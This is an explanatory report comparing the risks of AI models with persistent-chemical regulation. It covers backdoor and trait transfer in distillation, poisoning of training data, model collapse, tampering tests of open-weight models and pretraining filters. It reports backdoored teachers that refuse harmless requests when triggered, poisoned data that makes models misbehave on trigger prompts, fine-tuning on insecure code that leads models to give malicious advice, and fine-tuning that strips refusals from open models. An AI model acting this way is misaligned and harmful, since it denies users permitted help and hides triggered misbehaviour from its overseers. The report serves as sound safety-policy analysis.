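Traits often fail to pass from a teacher model to its students. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused harmless requests 99% or 100% of the time when a trigger was present. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 0% to 3% of the time, about as often as the original models. But students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5% of the time.

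A plausible reason is that a backdoor hardly affects a teacher model's output when the trigger is absent, so a student model can learn little about it from ordinary text. Knowledge of a test affects the output more broadly. Mansurov and colleagues found that teachers trained on test questions passed on some of the benefit, even to students trained only on number sequences.

The training data may contain triggers too. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers with their students in each of two arrangements. In one arrangement, every student was worse than its teacher at telling the real trigger from similar strings. The Qwen students were worse because the backdoor largely failed to pass to them. The Gemma students still reacted to the trigger 79% of the time, but they also reacted to the wrong strings 26% of the time, compared with 14% for their teachers.

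In the other arrangement, the Qwen and Llama students became more precise than their teachers. But Llama and Gemma students trained on the same triggered examples without a teacher learned the behaviour almost as well. The behaviour therefore came mostly from the examples, and a regulator without this comparison would have wrongly attributed it to the teacher.

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger worked in 89% of tests when the teacher had graded the student's own output during training, compared with 57% when the student had learned from the teacher's answers.

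The next table puts several of these results on the same scale. König and colleagues reported their own ratios, and the others are calculated from the published scores. The owl and backdoor ratios use the original model in place of a control student.

| Trait | Teacher and student | Rise in teacher | Rise in student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (König and colleagues) | Both Llama-2 | 93 points | 23 points | 0.25 |
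| Unsafe answers (König and colleagues) | Both Qwen2.5 | 88 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Naming the owl (Vo and colleagues) | Both Qwen2.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 0.56 |
| Score on hard science questions (Mansurov and colleagues) | Qwen3, smaller student | 32.4 | 5.1 | 0.16 |
| Score on school science questions (Mansurov and colleagues) | Qwen3, smaller student | 6.9 | 8.0 | 1.16 |
| Backdoor, through text (Mansurov and colleagues) | Both Gemma | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
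| Backdoor, through probabilities (Mansurov and colleagues) | Both Gemma | 98.5 | 84 | 0.85 |

The ratio of 1.16 does not show magnification. The student finished at 57% on the school questions, far below the teacher's 81%. The teacher had little room to improve because it already scored 74% before extra training, while the smaller student started at 50%. A regulator would therefore need to check both that the ratio exceeds 1 and that the student shows more of the trait than the teacher.

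### Data from hosted models

Hosted models can also pass on traits, as OpenAI's did to Alpaca. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

The experiments suggest some limits on what a rival's model could inherit by accident. A hosted model's customers normally receive finished text without the full probabilities, and a rival usually trains a model with different starting weights. Both should make backdoors and other hidden traits less likely to be passed on. The rival's model can still learn what the text openly shows, such as a skill, a habit of flattery or a factual error.

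Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model on their servers. A customer can then create a student with the same base as the teacher, as Cloud and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. The host can at least withdraw such a student.

### A nonsense phrase in the shared stock

In the cases so far, someone chose a teacher and a student. Traits can also reach models through the huge collections of web pages and documents that developers train on, where a teacher is often impossible to identify.

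The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how an error can pass through training data into models. It has appeared in scientific papers and in the output of several language models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s. When someone digitised them, the software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

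The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still produced it. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers train on.

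The scientific record proved hard to clean up. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in a paper in November 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, and another publisher, MDPI, corrected a different one. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a third paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", though Snoswell and colleagues say it later issued a correction.

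This is good evidence of presence and fairly good evidence of uptake, but not evidence of magnification, because nobody measured whether later models produce the phrase more often than earlier ones. The test also used passages from the articles where the error began, so it does not show how often the models would write the phrase unprompted. It is unclear how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model, and at least two could not have, since they appeared before GPT-3 existed.

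Correcting the papers does not correct models already trained on them. Filtering out the phrase before training would work for this one error but would also remove articles that explain the mistake. Developers must also know about an error before they can filter it, and this one attracted attention only because it was so odd.

### AI-generated text on the web

The amount of machine-written text that developers collect from the web has grown quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) analyses more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026. After correcting for errors in detection software, it finds that the share of pages containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026.

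*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) gives a lower figure from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Of 10,000 random pages collected in July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. This stricter definition may partly explain the gap, since a page can contain some AI-generated text without AI having written most of it. The samples and detection methods also differ.

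New web pages contain far more machine-written text than old ones. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and those pages may not be typical. But if AI writing remains much more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, its overall share will keep rising as new pages replace or outnumber old ones.

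Developers can influence how much AI-generated text they collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found the least AI text on the pages most central to the web's network of links, and much less on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A developer who favours those pages would collect less AI text than one who samples the web at random.

None of these percentages is a transfer ratio. A page may contain AI-generated text that is accurate and harmless, and detectors cannot identify which of the writer model's traits a student model would learn from it.

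### Model collapse and how to avoid it

The best-studied danger of training on machine-written text is model collapse, which Burden and colleagues illustrate with disappearing red hats. Keeping human-written data helps, as a simple example shows. Suppose a rare pattern makes up 1% of human text, and every model reproduces it at 80% of the rate in its training data. The pattern then makes up 0.8% of the output of the first model, which trains only on human text. If every later model trains only on its predecessor's output, the pattern makes up 0.11% of the tenth model's output and eventually disappears.

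Now suppose instead that a share *s* of each later model's training data comes from its predecessor and the rest is human text. The rate *r* at which models produce the pattern then settles where

*r* = 0.8 × [(1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × *r*]

With half the data from each source, *r* settles at 0.67%. The pattern becomes rarer but survives, because human text replaces some of what is lost each round. If a filter then removes half of the machine-written text, *s* falls to a third and *r* rises to 0.73%. The 80% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out chance, which can eliminate a very rare pattern sooner.

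Research on real models suggests the same. Xie and Hu (2026) report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that developers can reduce it by keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it. The safe amount of synthetic data depends on the task, and even a small share can cause some loss. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, can help developers filter that output, but only if the model added them.

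Xie and Hu also report that researchers generally consider a model's collapse irreversible. But a developer who has kept the original human data can train a new model from scratch, which is why Burden and colleagues worry about who owns clean data from before 2022.

Model collapse is the clearest AI counterpart to magnification, since the damage can grow with every generation. Unlike subliminal learning, it comes from the repeated training itself and not from a particular trait in the first teacher. A regulator examining a new model could not tell how much it would add to the problem, because that depends on how much of its output people publish and what later developers mix with that output.

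### Predicting transfer before release

Regulators can currently measure how a known trait transfers between two specific models, but they cannot reliably predict its transfer for a model that hasn't been built yet. Chemists face a milder version of this problem, since D4 builds up in fish but not in mammals. However, they can choose a few representative species, which change slowly, while new AI models appear every month.

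A teacher model's behaviour is a useful but insufficient guide to how much of a trait will pass to its student. Tang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer an animal using documents that included statements about that animal. When they moved those statements from the end of the documents to the start, the teacher's preference stayed about as strong, but much less of it passed to the student. Vo and colleagues' eight teachers all named the owl every time but produced very different amounts of usable data.

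Other clues may come from inside the models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in two open models, a single consistent shift in internal activity carries the trait. Before training a student, Hadley and Gultepe detected signs of a teacher's bias by calculating how the teacher's data would change the original model's weights. But this worked for only one way of creating the bias and required access to the original model. Neither method yet gives reliable predictions for an unknown student.

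The most promising result for predicting transfer comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared 13 versions of the same model saved at different points in its original training. They used each version as both teacher and student, which gave 169 combinations. Transfer was close to the product of two numbers, one for how well the teacher passes on a trait and one for how readily the student takes it up, with a correction for versions close together in training. In most of the models they examined, this formula worked well on combinations that weren't used to fit it, explaining 90% to 97% of the variation for Pythia.

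Nobody has shown that the same formula works for unrelated models. If it did, a regulator could test a new teacher on a few standard students and estimate its effect on many others. The two numbers can also vary with the trait, and a model that is good at passing traits on may be poor at taking them up, so testing a pair in one direction is weak evidence about the other direction.

The regulator must also decide which traits to test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a student acquires one preference, its preference for similar things often rises too. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes a less obvious trait, a tendency to choose a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests. It transferred in seven of eight models, with effects ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. A reviewer who tests only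 for the trait that caused concern could easily miss one like this.

For an open-weight release, however, a copy of the model itself is one important student that the developer can test in advance. Anyone who downloads the weights can train a copy on the original's output, and traits usually transfer through text much more strongly when the two models share a base. Before release, a developer could test this pair, along with a few popular open models as students, using both text and full probabilities. The results would apply only to the pairs and traits tested, so a high ratio would be a good reason for concern, but a low one would not rule out the trait passing to a later model.

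## Harm: judging a model by what it can do once modified

Before a laboratory tests a chemical for toxicity, it decides which organism to expose, how much of the chemical to use and which effect to look for. In one standard test, water fleas live in several concentrations of the chemical for three weeks while technicians count their offspring. Because these choices are fixed, another laboratory can repeat the test to check the result.

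No regulator has fixed the same choices for AI models. A comparable test would have to specify a harm, a user and a modification.

| Toxicity test | Model test | OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The harm that the model might help someone to cause | Biological threats and cyberattacks |
| Organism | The person whose abilities the model might raise | For biology, a novice |
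| Dose | How much effort someone puts into modifying the model | Further training by experts with a computing budget of $1 million or more |

### Choosing the user and the modification

Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial in advance. Otherwise one company could clear a model because it assumed a lone amateur, and another could reject the same model because it assumed a state laboratory, even though both measured correctly.

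The person who modifies a model may not be the one who uses it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's. The framework, from the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), notes that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Its reasoning implies that a test should specify both who modifies the model and who uses it, and for biology the cautious pairing is an expert who modifies it and a novice who uses it.

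A laboratory could measure what a model can do as released, after ordinary commercial fine-tuning, after a modification that costs a few hundred dollars, and after one that costs a million dollars. If the model became dangerous only after the million-dollar modification, few groups could make the dangerous version, although one of them might publish it. Researchers have no agreed unit for the amount of modification, however. Casper and colleagues note that some count training steps while others count text, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare.

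### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to answer. One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused, so its score showed almost nothing about what it could do. Human experts scored about 20%, and a copy of the model that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology outscored them.

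People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that trains a model on its own letters could therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

Existing safeguards do not last long against someone who wants to remove them. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of protective methods often claim their methods resist thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some developers try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous material, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in a November 2025 update that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this.

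Innocent fine-tuning is the closest parallel to the breakdown products that REACH assesses, because it can change a model's safety without anyone intending harm. Deliberate modification is more like making a poison from a legal ingredient. Unlike a compound's likely breakdown products, the fine-tunes that people might make from a model cannot all be listed, so a test would have to cover a few common modifications and one determined attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible.

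Testers now also examine some hosted models without their safeguards. The non-profit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of several versions of one OpenAI model, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio also found that an early version, with only its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI corrected this before launch. Testing the safeguards was worthwhile because OpenAI controls them on its own servers. With downloadable weights, a good result on the same test would mainly apply to users who do not modify the model.

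### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, tried to find the most harm the model could do. OpenAI's staff played the part of attackers who could not build such a model themselves but had the skill and money to train it much further, and they used the company's own best training methods. They covered biology and cybersecurity, and left out the model's ability to improve AI systems because it was far from OpenAI's threshold for concern.

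OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the modified gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's other tests. Zhang's figure, which put it slightly behind OpenAI's best closed model, presumably refers to a different version or comparison. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio tested it separately and found it about level with o3, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open model, though on most tests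 some existing open model came close to the unmodified gpt-oss.

Further training did little to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity skills. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it had hints. Removing refusals did not help because the unmodified gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

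Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not modify the rival open models, whose worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than their scores, so gpt-oss may have added even less than the comparison suggested.

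However, the estimate of the model's own abilities could be too low, because the training data was fairly small and the software tools around the model were simple. Better tools can make the same weights more capable years later, whereas a chemical does not become more toxic when laboratories improve. The argument also depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, and OpenAI wanted to release the model. SecureBio's tests partly check the scores, but not where OpenAI set its threshold.

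### Which other developers have tested modified versions

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six described some selection of training data for safety, but only gpt-oss had a tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has modified its weights. They knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, though they add that some developers may have run one without reporting it.

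A literature search found one clear addition since then. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company tested versions with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), also by the company, adds that it ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether the model helped with weapons and cyberattacks.

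Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The model card includes that conclusion but not the altered versions' scores, so it is less useful to an outside reviewer than OpenAI's paper. The company also sells a fine-tuning service, which gives it a commercial interest in models that people can adapt.

Two later releases involved safety testing before publication, though the tests did not necessarily cover modified versions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) announced that the company would host the model first and publish its weights after outside testing. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.AI published its weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to go further and require worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning before any frontier open-weight release.

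Outsiders can test a model once its weights are public. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering, some hostile and some innocent, to 21 open-weight models, including versions with built-in defences. A regulator could ask developers to run the same tests before release. Casper and colleagues warn that no toolkit yet covers the full range of possible modifications, and that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well only on tests the developers choose themselves.

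### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more durable safeguard may be to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Before training, developers filter out documents on selected topics, such as the methods behind biological weapons. Anyone who wants the missing ability must then teach it to the model, which takes more work than removing its refusals.

Experiments on language models support this. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others in which models trained on filtered data withstood thousands of steps of hostile training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove most of the material on a technical field. It does much less to prevent simple behaviours such as writing offensive text, which a model can learn from very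 few examples.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data seems to have achieved little. The company removed some hazardous biological material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the resulting model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, since a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset.

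Filtering pretraining data may also suit some kinds of model better than others. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute studied protein models rather than language models. It found that filtering removed the targeted abilities while sparing others, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. These models are smaller than leading language models, so they are easier to retrain.

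People may start modifying a model soon after its release, as they did in 2024 with a biological model called Evo. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a report by a US government agency, quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on the case. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect people. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapies use them, but the center took the case as a sign that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is far from final.

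In O'Brien's experiments, a model trained on filtered data still answered questions about biological threats effectively when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answers. Thinking Machines Lab adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed. In computer security, attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, so filtering it out would make the model less useful to both. A regulator should therefore expect a better result from a filtered model, but still test it after further training and with relevant documents provided.

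### Marginal risk

A model can score highly on a dangerous task and still add little risk if people can already do the task in other ways. This added risk is called its marginal risk.

A regulator who compares only total scores could restrict the wrong model, because those scores don't show what a model adds to existing tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a modified model finds security flaws in 60 of 100 outdated programs. Free scanning software and older open models together already find flaws in 70 of the 100, including 58 of the same 60, so releasing the new model would raise the total from 70 to 72. Another model might find flaws in only 30 programs, but if no existing tool could handle 15 of those, releasing it would add 15 programs to the total instead of 2.

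The answer depends on what counts as already available. NTIA compared open models with search engines, closed models and free security tools such as Metasploit. It judged in 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding is now out of date, but NTIA's point about physical barriers is still relevant. Someone who knows how to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

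Closed models are an awkward baseline because they can change after the comparison. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, reasoning that attackers can sometimes get round a hosted model's safeguards. If the host improves those safeguards or withdraws the model, an open model that added almost nothing to what attackers could do on the day of its release could add a great deal a year later.

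The harm a model can do also depends on how easy it is to use. Thinking Machines Lab says it is important, but not sufficient, that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities. It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse. Even compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. An equally capable model that ran on a laptop would reach far more people, including those whose requests a hosting company would notice and block.

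The PBT criteria in chemical law apply to a new substance even if similar pollutants are already in the river, since every tonne adds to the stock. But a second source for the same instructions adds much less risk than the first, so marginal risk is a more reasonable test for models than it would be for chemicals.

### When small increases add up

If regulators look only at marginal risk, a series of acceptable releases can lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose public models help a novice through 40% of the steps in a dangerous procedure, and regulators consider 60% intolerable. If they allow any release that adds no more than three percentage points, seven releases that each add three points would bring the total to 61%, even though each model made little difference on its own.

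Rival developers make this more likely, because each company's release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues based their case for releasing gpt-oss partly on marginal risk, but they warn about this sequence and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues ask developers to regularly review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release.

A regulator could also compare every model with the best one available on a fixed date, instead of with last month's best. If the limit were ten points above the starting level of 40%, the first three releases would pass and the fourth, at 52%, would not. A fixed limit is most useful before any public model has crossed it. If a developer outside the regulator's reach published the fourth model anyway, holding back others of equal ability would protect hardly anyone.

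### What would make a dataset toxic

A synthetic dataset can cause harm only when someone reads it or trains a model on it. The most obvious toxic datasets contain dangerous instructions, which a reviewer can find by reading the data. With other datasets, the danger appears only in the trained model.

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, whatever the model's size. In a dataset of one million documents, 250 is 0.025%, so the EU's 0.1% limit for PBT components in mixtures would be four times too high. It would be even more lenient for a larger dataset, which makes a percentage limit unsuitable.

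Data can also cause harm outside its own subject. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. A reviewer reading that data would have seen faulty programs but no bad advice. Traits inherited from a teacher model can be even harder to spot.

The most direct test would be to train a few standard models on the dataset and compare them with control models across many kinds of request. This test would probably have caught the effect of the insecure code, but it could easily miss the 250 documents, because a tester would have to guess the prompts that trigger the bad behaviour.

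The harm a dataset can do also depends on the purpose of the training. A collection of harmful requests could teach one model to comply with them and another to recognise and block them. A regulator would have to specify which use it was judging. The dataset's publisher has no more control over how others use it than a model's developer has over how others fine-tune the model.

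## Whether irreversibility alone is reason enough to hold back a release

Tests of a model before release cover only the traits, student models and modifications that testers thought to try. A regulator might therefore favor a simpler rule of holding back any file that nobody could recall after release, even without proof that it is harmful. Some chemists support a similar rule for long-lived chemicals, called the P-sufficient approach.

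### The chemists' argument

Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, set out the reasoning in full. By "high persistence" they mean, for example, a half-life of more than six months in at least one medium, though they leave the exact legal limit for later. The argument has four steps:

1. If people keep releasing a highly persistent chemical, it spreads widely and its level in the environment rises for many years.
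2. As the level rises, harmful effects become more likely, including effects that nobody has thought to test for.
3. When scientists discover such an effect, ending the releases does not end the exposure for years or decades, and cleaning up is feasible only at the most polluted sites.
4. Since nobody can list every possible effect in advance, regulators should accept high persistence in place of proof of harm.

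To illustrate the build-up, Cousins and colleagues modelled four imaginary chemicals in the lower atmosphere, the top 100 metres of the ocean and the top 10 centimetres of soil. Each entered the air at 100 moles (a chemist's unit of quantity) an hour. The chemicals differed only in half-life and log Kow, a measure of affinity for fat.

| Chemical | Half-life | Log Kow | Final amount | Time to reach 99.9% of it |
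|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 2 | 6,920 moles | 20 days |
| B | 2,000 days | 2 | 4.14 million | 33 years |
| C | 2 days | 8 | 6,940 | 20 days |
| D | 2,000 days | 8 | 3.69 million | 48.5 years |

The stock formula would give a thousandfold difference between the short-lived and long-lived chemicals. The difference here is 530- to 600-fold, because 40% to 47% of the losses of B and D come from drifting into the stratosphere, the deep ocean or deep soil, where the chemicals still exist but are outside the model.

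A millionfold difference in affinity for fat changed the final amount of the long-lived chemicals by only about 11%. It mainly changed where they went, with 90% of chemical B staying in the air and 72% of chemical D ending up in soil. Cousins and colleagues conclude that regulators do not need evidence of bioaccumulation to worry about a highly persistent chemical.

They also simulated releases that rose for ten years and then fell to zero over the next ten. The level of C rose and fell with the releases, but the level of D kept rising for four and a half years after the peak, and D was still present many years after the releases stopped.

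Three families of chemicals provide the historical evidence.

| Chemicals | Production began | What scientists found | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, used in refrigeration and foams | Late 1930s | In the 1970s, that they destroy stratospheric ozone | Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later a phase-out by 2000, but the ozone layer takes decades to recover |
| PCBs, industrial chlorine compounds | 1929 | From the late 1960s, build-up in Baltic wildlife and then harm to seals and eagles; in the 1980s, possible harm to unborn children | Some Western countries acted from the late 1970s, but levels in soil, sediment and wildlife fall very slowly |
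| PFAS | Late 1940s | In the 2000s, contamination of wildlife and human blood around the world; later, effects on the immune system | Levels of PFOS in people began to fall after its manufacturer 3M acted in 2000–2002, but by 2019 there was no clear trend in the environment |

The danger from CFCs is a good example of an effect that nobody was looking for. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the atmosphere, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Toxicity tests on animals would not have revealed the danger, which came from a chemical reaction high in the atmosphere.

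These families are well known partly because they did so much damage, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often persistent chemicals are harmful. Cousins and colleagues say other highly persistent chemicals will very likely have some kind of environmental impact, but they base this on the known cases. They would also flag trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent chemical, even though its known toxicity is fairly low.

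A flagged chemical would not automatically be banned. Companies would have to estimate and minimise their emissions of it, and regulators would divide its uses into essential and non-essential. A use is essential if people's health or safety depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. Non-essential uses would end first, while essential ones could continue with measures to prevent leaks.

### PFAS as a single class

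In *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management as a chemical class* (2020), Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to thousands of chemicals at once. PFAS differ widely in structure, use and toxicity, but they all contain groups of carbon and fluorine atoms that hardly ever break down. The vast majority of PFAS either last indefinitely or turn into other PFAS that do.

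The EU is now considering a restriction on the whole class of PFAS. Five national authorities submitted the proposal in January 2023 (National Law Review, *RAC Adopts Opinion on Proposed REACH Restriction Proposal for PFAS*, 2026). The law firm CMS says it covers about 14,000 chemicals (*Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*). The European Court of Auditors, in its 2026 report on the EU's approach to PFAS, estimates that about 10,000 PFAS exist and that industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them.

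Two committees at ECHA have assessed the proposal. The risk committee finished in March 2026, and the socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027.

The PFAS restriction, the most ambitious yet proposed under REACH, is based on evidence of harm as well as persistence. ECHA (2026) lists bioaccumulation, mobility and certain health problems among the hazards its risk committee confirmed. The committee also considers any release potentially harmful because it treats PFAS as having no safe threshold, as CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) explains.

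The toxicological objections are to grouping such different substances together. Tests on a few PFAS cannot establish how toxic thousands of others are, and regulators have traditionally worried less about very large molecules, such as plastics, because living things do not easily absorb them. Cousins and colleagues reply that harm need not be biological, citing animals that die after swallowing plastic or getting tangled in it.

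Industry's arguments are largely about costs and substitutes. According to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, the socio-economic committee had to consider both, along with transition periods, and its draft opinion supported targeted exemptions. In *Lobbying in the 'forever chemicals' industry across Europe*, the Bristol professor Fooks describes a huge industry campaign to weaken the restriction.

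Waiting is also expensive. A European Commission study estimates that PFAS pollution will cost €440 billion or more by mid-century, according to *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026). *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) estimates healthcare costs alone at €52 billion to €84 billion a year, which would exceed €440 billion within nine years. The two estimates evidently differ in scope. The Commission's health figure includes only a few regulated PFAS, according to *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050* (The Brussels Times).

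### The same argument about model weights

Applied to AI, the chemists' argument would be that published weights spread and multiply, that more copies make misuse and unforeseen effects more likely, and that a developer who later discovers a problem cannot withdraw the copies. It would follow that a regulator should hold back weights simply because their release is irreversible. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the most capable models but would not go that far, since they want weaker models to stay open.

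Harm depends less on quantity for models than for chemicals. A fish in more polluted water absorbs more of the pollutant, but a person gains nothing from a second copy of the same file. The harm from a model depends on how many people have a copy and what they do with it. For a common harm such as sexual deepfakes, twice as many users might mean roughly twice as many victims.

The risk of catastrophic misuse grows differently, because it levels off once enough people have the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them will is about 0.1% with 1,000 people, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. Another ten million people would barely change it. In reality, people who want to do harm will look for a copy, so the first public copy may add more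 risk than the next million.

Harm can also grow with use through shared flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, one vulnerability can make them fail together. That risk depends on how much of the market relies on the same model, so a popular hosted model could create it too.

Persistence also prolongs benefits. PFAS are useful in a raincoat, but nearly everything they do after escaping into a river is unwanted. A copied model, by contrast, can be as useful to its recipient as it was to the first user, and some uses its developer never foresaw will be good. A longer life increases a model's total effect, but we can't tell from persistence alone whether that effect is good or bad.

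The unexpected harms of releasing a model may still outweigh the unexpected benefits. Most benefits of an open model are moderate and spread over many users, who could often get them a little later from another model. A single engineered epidemic could do more harm than all of these benefits combined. But this is a reason to worry about models that could help cause an epidemic, and a regulator can identify those only by testing what models can do.

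When a problem is discovered after an open model's release, the model file is hard to recall, but the harm is only sometimes hard to reverse. Companies can, for example, repair software flaws found with the model. Chemical regulators have fewer such remedies, since filtering a chemical out of drinking water doesn't remove it from the ocean.

A rule based on persistence alone would also cover a far larger share of files than of chemicals. Cousins and colleagues stress that their approach would affect only a small subset of the organic chemicals on the market. A rule against releasing files that nobody can recall would cover textbooks, ordinary software and even tiny models that sort photographs.

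The precautionary principle does not make irreversibility alone a reason to hold back a release. Under the version that Cousins and colleagues quote, a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This requires a threat of damage, and a file that nobody can delete is not damage in itself. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle obliges states to regulate AI, but their argument concerns the threat of human extinction and AI development in general.

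Irreversibility justifies more caution about a given danger. If a model's host could stop a harm after a tenth of it had occurred, the host could accept ten times the probability of that harm for the same benefit. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones. Under such a rule, irreversibility lowers the level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, but a model with no dangerous capability would still pass.

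### What people lose when weights stay private

Some research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, have to examine its internal activity, which they can't do through a hosted service that returns only text. Outsiders can also use open weights to check a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools that criminals would use, which makes the test more realistic. Since archived weights keep working, researchers can also repeat an experiment years later.

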